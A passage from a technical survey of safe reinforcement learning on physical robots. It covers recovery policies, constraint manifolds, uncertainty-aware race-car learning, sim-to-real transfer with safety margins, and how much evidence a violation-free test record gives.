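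The robot learned to walk in both directions on three surfaces. The motion times in this table assume that it ran at exactly 50 Hz.

| Surface | Control steps for both policies | Motion at 50 Hz | Total time | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | about 120,000 | 40 minutes | 1.5 hours | None in two runs, two in the third |
| Doormats with crevices | 150,000 | 50 minutes | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
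| Soft mattress | 200,000 | 67 minutes | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |

The robot was therefore running its policy for less than half of the time on the flat floor and about a fifth of the time on the other surfaces. Part of the remaining time was spent getting up, since each reset takes more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole episode. Estimating robot time by only dividing the number of steps by the control rate, as was done earlier for Safety Gym, can thus give a figure that is too low by a factor of two to five.

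Ha and colleagues compared the number of falls in simulation, where they could repeat the training many times. With the tilt limit, the robot fell about 40 times before it learned a successful policy, compared with more than 100 times without the limit. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, but finding that weight takes several training runs, which is rarely feasible on a real robot.

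Forty falls are acceptable for a light robot that can stand up again, but a heavier robot might break in its first fall. Ha and colleagues designed a stand-up controller for the Minitaur by hand. Its cables hung from a swinging rod to prevent tangling, and a filter smoothed its jerky exploratory movements to reduce wear on the motors. A policy trained on the flat floor could not walk on the mattress or the doormats, so each new surface required several more hours of training.

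### A second policy that takes over near danger

The multiplier of Ha and colleagues adjusts a single policy that has to pursue reward and safety at once. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, argue that these aims often conflict, and give each its own policy. A *task policy* learns only to earn reward, and a *recovery policy* learns only to get the robot out of danger. The algorithm has four steps:

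1. Before the robot learns the task, the designer collects examples of violations, for instance by steering the robot into obstacles from various positions.
2. A safety critic, the kind of network described earlier, learns from these examples to estimate the risk $Q(s,a)$ of a later violation. The recovery policy learns to pick actions that make this estimate as low as possible.
3. The robot then starts to learn the task. At each step, the task policy proposes an action $a^{\text{task}}$, and the robot executes

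$$a_t=\begin{cases}a^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(s_t,a^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon\\ a^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a^{\text{rec}}$ comes from the recovery policy and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk.

4. All three networks keep learning from the results. The task policy learns as if the robot had executed its own proposal, even when the recovery policy acted.

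The last rule keeps the filter from distorting what the task policy learns. In simulation, the task policy rarely succeeded when Thananjeyan and colleagues left this rule out.

The discount factor determines how much a future collision adds to the critic's risk estimate. If the wheeled robot is 0.9 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and needs 1 m to stop, it will hit the wall in about 0.7 seconds, or 14 steps at 20 Hz, even under full braking. With a discount factor of 0.8, the critic's estimate for this certain collision is $0.8^{14}$, or about 0.04. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the task policy may therefore drive the robot into a state from which no recovery policy can save it. With a factor of 0.95, the estimate is 0.49 and the recovery policy takes over. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a factor spreads the estimated risk over so many states that the critic can barely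 distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

Their physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot, whose arms are expensive, delicate and driven by cables that make them imprecise. The arm had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles, and all it received was a camera image from above. Any contact ended the episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each algorithm three times and scored it by

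$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}.$$

Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best algorithm tested on the arm. The others included SAC without constraints and a Lagrangian version of it. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with one added to each, so it does not show how safe the robot was. A run with 59 successes and 19 violations scores 3, while a run with 19 successes and the same number of violations scores 1. In most of the simulated tasks, the other methods succeeded about as often as Recovery RL but had many more violations, so at least there the advantage came mainly from having fewer violations.

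The score also leaves out the violations that Thananjeyan and colleagues staged beforehand, and the robot seems to learn about danger mostly from those. In a simulated task where an arm had to pull one block out of a group without toppling the others, performance collapsed when the critic and the recovery policy started untrained, but dropped much less when they stopped learning after the first phase. The method still did well when the earlier data was cut from 20,000 steps to 1,000, which is 50 seconds of motion at 20 Hz. A robot can easily collect that much if slow, supervised contact with an obstacle does it no harm, but staging violations is impractical when they could damage the robot, as a fall down a staircase could.

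The type of earlier data may also explain why Recovery RL was hardly safer than SAC in most of Luo and Ma's tests. Their data came from random actions and a safe policy instead of staged violations, so it may have given the critic few useful examples near the boundary.

Recovery RL has no proof of safety. When violations occurred in simulation, the recovery policy was usually already in control, so the critic had predicted the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could call a person at that point, if one can respond in time.

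*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) applies the same division to simulated and real four-legged robots. A recovery policy takes over when the robot nears a violation, and returns control to the learner once it predicts that the robot will stay safe for the near future. The paper also analyses how errors in the model used for these predictions affect learning. On the real robot, the recovery policy occasionally failed to prevent a violation. The paper attributes these failures to imperfections in the policy and in the set of states that trigger it. According to the paper, improving both should let the robot explore more and learn faster.

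### An action space without unsafe directions

If the designer can write the constraints as formulas, the agent can learn using actions that are safe by construction. ATACOM, which Puze Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this by computing which directions of motion satisfy the constraints. They have since demonstrated it on a real robot arm that plays air hockey. The arm must keep its mallet on the table surface and inside the borders while it strikes the puck at speed.

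A simple version with one border shows how it works. Let $x$ be the position of the mallet and $x_{\max}$ the border. ATACOM introduces an extra variable $\mu$ and turns the constraint $x\le x_{\max}$ into an equation,

$$x+e^{\mu}=x_{\max}.$$

Since $e^{\mu}$ is always positive, any pair $(x,\mu)$ that satisfies the equation is safe. These pairs form a curve, called the *constraint manifold*, and the mallet is safe as long as it moves along this curve. Differentiating the equation gives $\dot x+e^{\mu}\dot\mu=0$, so the only permitted direction is a multiple of $(e^{\mu},-1)$. The agent's action $u$ sets the multiple. If we scale the direction to length 1 and write $s=e^{\mu}$ for the remaining clearance, the mallet moves at

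$$\dot x=\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\,u.$$

With distances in metres and a requested speed of 1 m/s, the mallet moves at 0.45 m/s when it is half a metre from the border and at 5 cm/s when it is 5 cm away. The agent can request any speed, because the mallet's actual speed falls to zero at the border. An arm with several joints and many constraints requires the same calculation with matrices. The rule that the mallet must stay on the table has no slack, so it removes one direction of motion.

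Because real controllers act in steps, the arm drifts slightly off the curve, and ATACOM adds a correction to bring it back. The robot needs no data to learn the constraints, so it can use all its experience to learn the task. But the designer must supply the arm's geometry and exact formulas for the constraints, and the motors must follow their commands closely. If the arm lags during a fast stroke, the mallet can still overshoot the border.

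### A race car with a cautious starting policy

The most recent experiments use neither exact constraints nor a random start. Wendl and colleagues tested a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car ran at 60 Hz, and both its motors and the motion-capture cameras tracking it had a delay. The cost increased with the car's kinetic energy when it touched a tyre, and there was an added penalty for leaving the arena.

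The car started with a cautious policy that Wendl and colleagues had trained in a simulator based on textbook physics. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the car depart from this policy only as long as it could still return to it within the safety budget. At each step, it checks whether

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

The sum is the cost so far. $Q_c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes action $a_t$ now and follows the cautious policy afterwards. Several neural networks learn to predict the car's motion, and $Q_c$ includes a penalty wherever their predictions disagree. If the inequality fails, the cautious policy takes over.

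Suppose the car has used 2 of its budget of 5, and there is no discounting. On a familiar stretch, the networks predict a further cost of 1, and the penalty for disagreement adds another 1. The total is 4, so the car may follow its learned policy. On an unfamiliar stretch, the predicted cost is the same but the penalty is 3. The total of 6 exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. More data bring the predictions closer together, and the car may later follow its learned policy there too.

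The learned policy trains inside the model, where it can try any action. Whenever the cautious policy would have taken over on the real system, the imagined episode ends, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would still have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely earn more reward itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, so that it collects data that reduce the disagreement. In simulated tasks, including one with the race car, takeovers became rarer during training. A version that did not end the imagined episodes kept incurring high costs because it received no signal that it had triggered the cautious policy.

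Wendl and colleagues repeated the physical experiment with five random seeds. After learning, the car earned roughly twice the reward of its starting policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second experiment, also with five seeds, they started from a policy trained only on recordings of the real car instead of one trained in a simulator. The recordings covered 25,000 steps, or about ten minutes of driving. The car again improved on its starting policy without exceeding the cost limit.

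The second experiment still depended on a simulator, which supplied the safe policy needed to drive the car for the recordings. The experiment shows that a car can improve a great deal within its limit when it starts from a cautious policy. However, Wendl and colleagues did not run an ordinary algorithm on the physical car for comparison, so the number of crashes SOOPER prevented is unknown.

Starting with a policy for a similar task also reduces the data needed. In a simulated Safety Gym task with a small goal, agents that learned from scratch had not learned the task after 200 episodes. SOOPER succeeded when it started with a policy for a larger goal. An agent that started with the same policy but used a hand-written braking routine as its fallback was also safe, but it learned more slowly.

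### A race car that plans with five models

SOOPER protects the car by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such penalties can make the agent too cautious, and that the exploration bonus needs careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, instead requires a policy to be safe in each of several models of the car. The version for physical robots uses five neural networks as these models.

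Suppose the budget is 15 and the networks predict total costs of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 28 for a new policy. The average is 10, so a method that used only the average would accept the policy. SBSRL rejects it because one network predicts a severe crash and could be right. If more driving showed that this network was wrong, its prediction would fall and the policy could become acceptable.

SBSRL encourages exploration through a second constraint, which requires the policy to visit enough states where the networks disagree. A policy that maximises reward often meets this constraint anyway, in which case the car does no extra exploration. If no safe policy can meet the exploration constraint, the algorithm drops it and maximises reward.

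Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with the same kind of car and the same task. The car's state has seven variables and its action has two. Because of the delays, a single measurement is not enough to predict what the car will do next, so the networks receive the last five measurements and actions, 45 numbers in all. Before learning began, the researchers recorded a safe but mediocre policy driving the real car for 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes at 60 Hz. They used the recordings to train the networks and the first policy.

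The car then learned over 75 episodes in each of three runs with different random seeds. It earned more reward than its starting policy and, according to Vignola and colleagues, always stayed safe, meaning within a budget of 15. They chose this budget to allow minor contact with the tyres while penalising hard collisions.

Unlike the test of SOOPER, this one included a comparison on the physical car. Vignola and colleagues repeated the training with a version that enforced the limit only on the average prediction of the five networks. This version started from the same recordings and trained networks but incurred higher costs during learning. Since the two versions differ only in how they treat uncertainty, this is the best evidence on a real robot that accounting for uncertainty makes learning safer. However, the evidence is limited to three runs, one car and one task.

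Both algorithms have theorems that guarantee safety throughout learning, but the theorems don't fully apply to the cars. They assume that the model's error bands contain the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues prove this for Gaussian processes, but say that their neural network version is a heuristic without the guarantee. Their theorem can also require a very large number of sampled models, and the car used five. In a simulated cart-pole task, five networks were enough to keep the agent safe throughout training, and using more increased its distance from the limit but slightly reduced its reward.

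### How much a clean record proves

When the theorem doesn't cover the robot, its record has to serve as evidence. If a policy violates its limit in a fraction $p$ of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence makes this chance exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

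The last column of the table assumes that each episode takes 30 seconds, including the reset.

| Episodes without a violation | Highest compatible violation rate | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 30 minutes |
| 75 | 3.9% | 38 minutes |
| 225 | 1.3% | 1.9 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 250 hours |

After 60 episodes without a violation, the robot may still violate its limit in up to about 5% of episodes. A single violation among the 60 would raise this upper bound to almost 8%.

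The calculation assumes one fixed policy, but a robot that learns changes its policy between episodes. A record with no violations then puts an upper limit only on the average violation rate of all the policies the robot used. The final policy, the one people will want to use, may be much worse than that average. If the first 59 policies never caused a violation and the 60th caused one in 95% of episodes, the robot would still have a 5% chance of completing one episode with each policy without a violation. Measuring the safety of the final policy requires stopping the learning and running that policy in new episodes.

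Combining runs with different seeds doesn't solve this problem. The three SBSRL runs total 225 learning episodes, but they end with three different policies. All three runs also used the same car and task, so they provide little evidence about what would happen on a wet floor or with a person in the way.

A limit on average cost is even harder to verify than a limit on the number of violations, because rare crashes can dominate the average. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest has an expected cost of 20, which exceeds a limit of 15. Yet it has a 22% chance of completing 75 episodes with no cost. Both race-car teams reported the mean cost over their seeds with its standard error. If none of the runs includes a rare crash, both figures will be too low.

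### Whether data or safety is the tighter limit

Robots have learned new skills quickly without a formal safety guarantee. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reports that a robot learned to walk in 20 minutes with a model-free algorithm, compared with two hours in 2018. At 20 Hz, 20 minutes is 24,000 steps, about 1/400 of the number used by the simplest robots in Safety Gym.

Robot arms have made similar progress with human help. In HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues published in 2024, a person watches the arm and takes over with a hand controller when it makes a mistake. The algorithm learns from these corrections, a few demonstrations and the arm's own attempts. It learned precise manipulation tasks, such as assembling parts, in 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot. The person's interventions reduce the risk. They also reduce the amount of data needed, because a correction shows the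 arm a good action that it might otherwise have taken hours to find. But the arm's safety depends on the person paying attention. The systems of 2025 and 2026 described earlier try to reduce the person's work.

The need for data no longer rules out learning a single, narrow skill on a robot. Safety now seems to be the tighter limit, though the evidence is indirect. The fast learners differ from the race cars in body and task, and they learn quickly partly because they are allowed to fail. A small robot can fall 40 times and lose only a few minutes, but a robot that must never fall can't learn this way. The closest to a fair test is the race car comparison, in which SBSRL improved on its starting policy within the same 75 episodes as the less cautious version, so its caution did not make learning impractical.

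The cautious methods, however, need a safe policy or recordings of safe behavior to start from, and someone has to produce these first. The race cars had a policy trained in a simulator or recordings of safe driving, and ten minutes of driving was enough only because they had this starting point. Without it, the robot would have to learn its first safe policy some other way, and it would be most likely to crash during that stage.

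Data become scarce again when a robot needs more than one skill. The Minitaur took 1.5 hours to learn to walk on a flat floor, 4.5 hours for doormats and 5.5 hours for a mattress. At five hours each, 20 surfaces would take 100 hours, and the robot would then have to recognise which surface it was on. The networks would also need data from each surface before they could predict its dangers.

Checking a policy can take far more data than learning it. The race car of Vignola and colleagues learned in 75 episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that its final policy exceeds the limit in fewer than one episode in 1,000 would take about 3,000 episodes with no violation, 40 times as many as the training took. Every change to the policy would require a new test. A valid proof would make most of this testing unnecessary, but the proofs do not cover these cars because the cars rely on neural networks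 to learn so quickly.

Resets add work to both learning and testing. Vignola and colleagues note that their method in effect requires someone to reset the car by hand after each episode, and both race-car teams list learning without resets as a problem for future work. Ha and colleagues nearly solved this problem for a robot that could walk back to the centre and stand up again, but a car that has crashed into a tyre may be unable to continue without help.

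## Policies trained in simulation and then run on robots

Many researchers avoid the shortage of robot data by letting the agent make its mistakes in a simulator and then running the trained policy on a robot. This is called *sim-to-real transfer*, or *zero-shot* transfer if the policy gets no further training on the robot. Wendl and colleagues trained a cautious starting policy for their race cars this way, but the cars kept learning after the transfer.

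### How the transfer works

1. The designer writes the safety function as code, and the simulator uses it to give the agent a cost at every step.
2. The simulator varies its own physics. In *domain randomisation*, it draws quantities such as friction, motor strength and delay at random. The policy then has to cope with a whole range of simulated robots, which the designer hopes will include the real one.
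3. The agent trains with an ordinary constrained algorithm, such as a Lagrangian method. Some methods add a safety margin for the mismatch between simulator and robot.
4. The designer freezes the policy, so that its weights no longer change, and copies it to the robot.

As in the simulated benchmarks, the algorithm sees only a cost, but somebody must be able to compute the safety function from the simulator's state. For instance, As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot to keep its joints away from their limits, with the cost

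$$c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any joint } j \text{ has } q_j>0.75\,q_j^{\max}\ \text{or}\ q_j<0.75\,q_j^{\min}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $q_j$ is the angle of joint $j$. No such formula exists for the owner's dislike of a robot near the painted wall. A designer would first have to learn that preference from people and then run the learned model inside the simulator.

If the designer trains a policy in simulation and then freezes it, the robot doesn't need to measure the cost for learning. The simulator can compute how fast a foot slips or how high it is above the ground, even if the robot has no sensor for either. People still need the cost to check whether the robot is safe.

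### Eleven constraints for legged robots

Engineers who train legged robots often combine ten or more reward terms, and tuning their weights can take months. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, replaced most of these terms with constraints. They trained their robots with three reward terms and eleven constraints. Six constraints limit how often something undesirable happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the robot's trunk touching the ground. The other five limit averages, such as the feet's mean slipping speed. Some constraints, such as one on the rhythm of the steps, are more about style than safety.

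The algorithm adds a *logarithmic barrier* for each constraint to the reward:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)+\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{11}\log\big(d_k-J_{C_k}(\pi)\big).$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ the expected total cost for constraint $k$, $d_k$ its limit, and $t$ a setting that controls how steep the barrier is. As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which pushes the policy back. Above the limit, the logarithm is undefined, and an untrained policy usually starts there. Kim and colleagues therefore use a temporary limit for the $i$-th update,

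$$d_k^i=\max\big(d_k,\ J_{C_k}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,d_k\big).$$

If the real limit is 25, the current cost is 80 and $\alpha=0.02$, the temporary limit is 80.5. When the cost falls to 60, the temporary limit drops to 60.5, and it keeps falling with the cost until it reaches 25. The policy can violate the real limit until then. Kim and colleagues say that safe exploration is not important when the robot trains in simulation.

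Training took 1.6 billion simulated steps. The policies run at 100 Hz, so a physical robot would have needed 185 days of continuous motion to collect as much data. The first policy, the "teacher", took about 24 hours to train on one desktop computer. It used information available only in the simulator, such as ground friction and the exact shape of the terrain. A second policy, the "student", then took eight hours to train to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensor readings.

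The method worked in simulation for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing 11 to 135 kg. Kim and colleagues ran the policies on two real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, without further training. Both walked steadily on stairs, slippery hills and loose planks, and Raibo climbed a slippery slope of about 32 degrees at 1 m/s.

The researchers checked three of the constraints using about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo's outdoor walks. The costs were 0.007 for joint angles, 0.001 for joint speeds and 0.002 for joint torques, well below the limit of 0.025. A joint-angle cost of 0.007 means that, on average, 0.7% of the joints were outside their permitted range at any moment. Most of the other constraints depended on quantities that were available in the simulator for training but that the robot's sensors could not directly measure, such as foot slip and contact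 between the trunk and the ground. The robot data therefore do not show whether those limits held.

*Agile But Safe* (2024) addresses the harder goal of making legged robots move at high speed without collisions. Joint sensors alone are not enough to verify safety in that task, because safety also depends on where the obstacles are.

### A margin for the mismatch

Domain randomisation normally applies the safety budget to the average cost over all the simulated robots, so a policy can meet the budget and still be unsafe on some of them. Suppose the wheeled robot drives at 2 m/s and starts full braking 1.2 m from the wall. In five simulators, the brakes slow it at 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 m/s². The robot hits the wall only with the weakest brakes, which need 1.25 m to stop it. If that crash costs 20 and the other four runs cost nothing, the average cost is 4, which is within a budget of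 5. But if the real brakes slow the robot at 1.6 m/s², it will crash every time.

The simulators may also all be wrong in the same direction. As et al. prove that domain randomisation can then produce an unsafe policy, however small the error. Suppose a risky action leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.55 in every simulator, a cautious one does so with probability 0.5, and the limit is 0.55. The agent chooses the risky action because it earns more reward and is within the limit in simulation. If both probabilities are 0.05 higher in reality, the risky action's probability is 0.6, which exceeds the limit. Training on a wider range of simulators may not help. When As et al. widened the range of a throttle setting for a simulated race car from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the resulting policy still exceeded its cost limit in the test environment.

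Their theory gives an upper bound on the cost on the real robot:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\xi}\,\mathbb E_{s,a}\big[D_{\xi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of simulated physics, and $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost under it. $D_\xi(s,a)$ is the distance between the next states that the simulator and the real robot would produce, and $L$ limits how sharply the expected future cost can change from one state to another. The average is over the states $s$ and actions $a$ that occur when the policy runs in simulation.

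Nobody can calculate the second term without data from the robot. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between $n$ simulators about the next state, and adds this to the cost during training:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is the value that simulator $i$ predicts for state variable $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

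After a tenth of a second of full braking, the five simulators predict speeds from 1.76 to 1.84 m/s, with a variance of 0.0008. At half braking, the spread is half as wide, so the variance is 0.0002. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, the penalty per step is 0.8 for full braking and 0.2 for half braking. Stopping from 2 m/s takes about ten steps of full braking or twenty of half braking, so the total penalty is about 8 for full braking and 4 for half braking. With a budget of 5, the robot has to brake early and gently, which is also safer if its brakes are weaker than expected.

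As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on the Go1. They trained policies with five seeds for each robot, then ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. SPiDR kept the average cost within its limit on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real robots. It also earned less reward on the car, because its faster policies often overshot the goal. The Go1 never fell in its SPiDR trials, but ten trials of one policy without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to 26%.

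The extra caution adds little computing time. As and colleagues report that their software can run 5 million training steps with SAC, or 200 million with PPO, in under an hour on one graphics card. A robot running at 20 steps per second would need about 69 hours for 5 million steps and 116 days for 200 million.

The theorem guarantees that the policy's expected cost on the real robot stays within the budget, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the term it replaces. The size of the penalty depends on $\lambda$, which the designer has to choose without knowing the true mismatch. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value, testing the policy on the robot, and lowering $\lambda$ until the measured cost is close to the budget. With this procedure, only the first deployment is zero-shot, and it is safe only if the initial $\lambda$ was large enough.

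A simpler way to leave a margin is to train with a smaller safety budget. As and colleagues tried this on the race car, and it lowered the safety cost on the real car, but not enough. With a budget of zero, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. A smaller budget also requires the same extra caution everywhere, including in situations that the simulator predicts well.

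### Collision forces that did not transfer

Joint angles are easy to simulate and measure, which may be one reason the constraints on them transferred well. Collision forces are much harder to simulate because they depend on how stiff the surfaces are and on what happens within a few milliseconds.

In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots* (2024), Abbas, Mehak and colleagues trained a UR5, an industrial arm designed to work near people, to pick up a cube. They compared an ordinary policy with one whose reward included penalties for collisions, excessive joint speed, and hitting something at more than 250 mm/s, a threshold from the ISO 10218 safety standard for industrial robots. Training took about 2.2 million simulated steps without an obstacle and 6.5 million with one. They then ran 20 tests on the real arm.

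| Average on the real arm | No obstacle: ordinary policy | No obstacle: safety-trained policy | Obstacle: ordinary policy | Obstacle: safety-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per episode | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Collisions with the obstacle per episode | – | – | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Speed violations per episode | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.26 | 2.05 |
| Force during a collision (N) | 34.9 | 37.1 | 24.1 | 32.0 |

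The safety-trained policy still avoided the obstacle on the real arm, but its restraint in speed and force did not transfer. In simulation, the two policies had almost the same number of speed violations, but on the real arm the safety-trained policy had five to eight times as many. In the simulated task without an obstacle, it had also learned to hit things at about half the speed of the ordinary policy. Abbas and colleagues expected this to reduce the force of real collisions, but the force was slightly higher.

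Penalizing collision speed in simulation did not make this arm's real collisions gentler. The researchers suggest that the simulator's physics engine may be responsible, because the way it calculates contact points affects both forces and speeds. The safety-trained policy also made more successful attempts to grasp the cube, which may have led to more contact.

The real arm also rarely succeeded. Without an obstacle, the safety-trained policy grasped the cube five times and the ordinary one three times, but each made only three grasps without a safety violation. With an obstacle, the safety-trained policy grasped the cube safely once and the ordinary one never did. The 2.5-point improvement that Abbas and colleagues report on the real arm therefore comes from a single grasp.

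### Robots that follow written instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. These models work with many objects and layouts, so a designer can't easily list the obstacles or write a formula for the distance to each one.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a model inside a learned world model instead of a conventional simulator. A video generator predicts what the camera would see after each group of eight actions. One small network detects task success from the predicted images, and another predicts the probability that each action will cause contact with an obstacle. The cost of an imagined run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. A Lagrange multiplier raises the penalty on this cost whenever the mean cost of 16 imagined runs exceeds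 0.2.

According to the paper, the method needs no hand-crafted safety function. The agent never receives a formula, but the contact network learned from labels that a conventional simulator produced by checking for collisions. A person therefore still had to define a collision in a simulator, even though a neural network later replaced this check. For each group of four tasks, the training data contained 1,500 simulated runs, half of them with collisions.

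This approach makes better use of unsafe experience than learning directly in the simulator. *SafeDojo* used 750 unsafe runs for each group of tasks and collected no more while training the policy. SafeVLA, an earlier method that applies a cost limit without a world model, accumulated 4,282 unsafe runs while training on one group.

On simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object, SafeDojo completed 53% of runs without contact, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. When the obstacles were further along the path, a layout that neither had trained on, both completed just under 50% without contact. Averaged over the tasks with nearby obstacles, SafeDojo touched an obstacle in 27% of runs. AEGIS, which filters the model's actions using control barrier functions, touched one in about 18%, but it completed half as many tasks as SafeDojo.

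The real-world test used Franka robot arms and five tasks, each with a box in the robot's path. Training for the real arms also used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. Each method had ten trials per task, and a success counted as safe only if the robot didn't touch the box.

| Task (10 trials each) | SafeDojo: completed | SafeDojo: completed safely | SafeVLA: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
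| Put a bowl on a plate | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Pick out an apple and put it on a plate | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Put bread in a toaster | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Stack two blocks | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Stack two blocks with two arms | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| All tasks (50 trials) | 38 | 35 | 18 |

*SafeDojo* says that the "modest trial count warrants cautious interpretation". Five safe successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%, so the results for single tasks are very uncertain. The overall advantage over SafeVLA, 35 safe successes to 18, is unlikely to be due to chance, but it applies only to these five tasks.

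The method does not guarantee safety on the real arms. Even in simulation, the constraint applies to predicted contact probabilities, and according to the paper, meeting it does not show that the robot will stay within a cost limit in deployment. The labels also record only whether contact occurred, so the method cannot distinguish a light touch from a hard blow and would not help with the problem that Abbas and colleagues found with collision forces.

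### Effects that the simulator leaves out

The most serious objection to training in simulation is that it guarantees nothing about effects the simulator omits. The objection also applies to SPiDR's penalty. If the five simulators of the wheeled robot differ only in brake strength, they all make the same prediction when the robot coasts onto a wet patch, so the penalty there is zero.

The theorem that justifies penalizing disagreement between simulators assumes that the real robot behaves much like the simulators taken together. It measures the difference between the robot and the simulators with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the robot can reach a state that is impossible in every simulator. Even when the divergence is finite, the theorem's bound includes a term for this difference, which disagreement between simulators cannot measure.

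One reply is that simulators tend to disagree in the same situations where they are wrong for other reasons. For example, the motion of a pole balanced upright is hard to predict whether the simulator's error is in the mass, the motor or the friction. To test this, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a simple model, then ran it in a more detailed simulator that included tyre forces and motor dynamics. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within its limit. This is evidence that the penalty can cover some effects the simple model leaves out, although the researchers chose those effects and had to be able to simulate them.

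A frozen policy can also adapt to some unfamiliar conditions without changing its weights. The student policies of Kim and colleagues estimate the ground conditions from recent sensor readings. Their robots walked over piles of leaves and on a moving cart, although the simulated terrain included only hills, steps and stairs. But if a robot's joints wear until it behaves unlike any version simulated in training, a frozen policy cannot learn from the change.

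Freezing the policy makes testing easier, however, because every run then tests the same policy. By the earlier estimate, showing a violation rate below 0.1% would take 25 hours of testing, far less than the 185 days that Kim and colleagues' training would have taken on a robot. But the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

The proofs for safety filters depend on a model too, but some filters check the model while the robot is running, as the one on Fisac and colleagues' drone did. A policy trained in simulation has no such check unless the designer adds one. *SafeDojo* recommends runtime monitoring and human oversight for this reason, and As and colleagues suggest combining simulation with cautious learning on the robot, as SOOPER does.

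## The methods compared

The table below compares 21 methods by what the designer must supply, what the proof covers and how much data the method used. Twenty of them appeared earlier. The other is SEVI, a method from October 2026 that trains a neural network on a real robot arm.

SEVI builds on Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over when a safety critic predicts danger. A critic can be badly wrong about situations that its data did not include, so Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train one that also estimates how much evidence it has. For each state and action, their network outputs four numbers: $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An S-shaped curve turns $m$ into a predicted risk between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty is

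$$\sigma^2=\frac{\beta}{\nu\,(\alpha-1)}.$$

On the real arm, the recovery policy takes over if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. Suppose the risk is 0.3, with $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$. If the evidence is weak ($\nu=2$), the uncertainty is 0.5 and the recovery policy takes over. If the evidence is stronger ($\nu=4$), the uncertainty is 0.25 and the arm carries out its original action.

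The arm had to plug a USB connector into a slot on a motherboard without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. Each method trained in three sessions of three hours each. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per session, or one every 12 minutes. The average was 32 when only the predicted risk could trigger the recovery policy, and 56 for an ordinary learning system with no recovery policy. SEVI also had the highest success rate after training, 83%. But it needed 200 demonstrations of how to recover from near-failures, and Shithil and Liu used 50 failed runs to set the two thresholds. When they added distracting objects or changed the layout of the cables, the critic detected only 57% of the unsafe runs.

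In the table, a reward or cost counts as measured if the agent receives it as a number after each step, even if a person wrote the formula. "Trained" means the method learned on a physical robot, and "transferred" means a policy learned in simulation and then ran on a physical robot.

| Method | Safety function | Reward | Dynamics | Safe start | Guarantee, and when it holds | Physical machine | Data used |
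|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Known | Measured | Coarse model | Safe state | No violation, during and after training | None | None for the shield |
| Barrier-function filter | Known | Measured | Rough model, error learned | Safe state | Stays in the safe set with high probability, during training | None | About 1,000 points at a time for the model's error |
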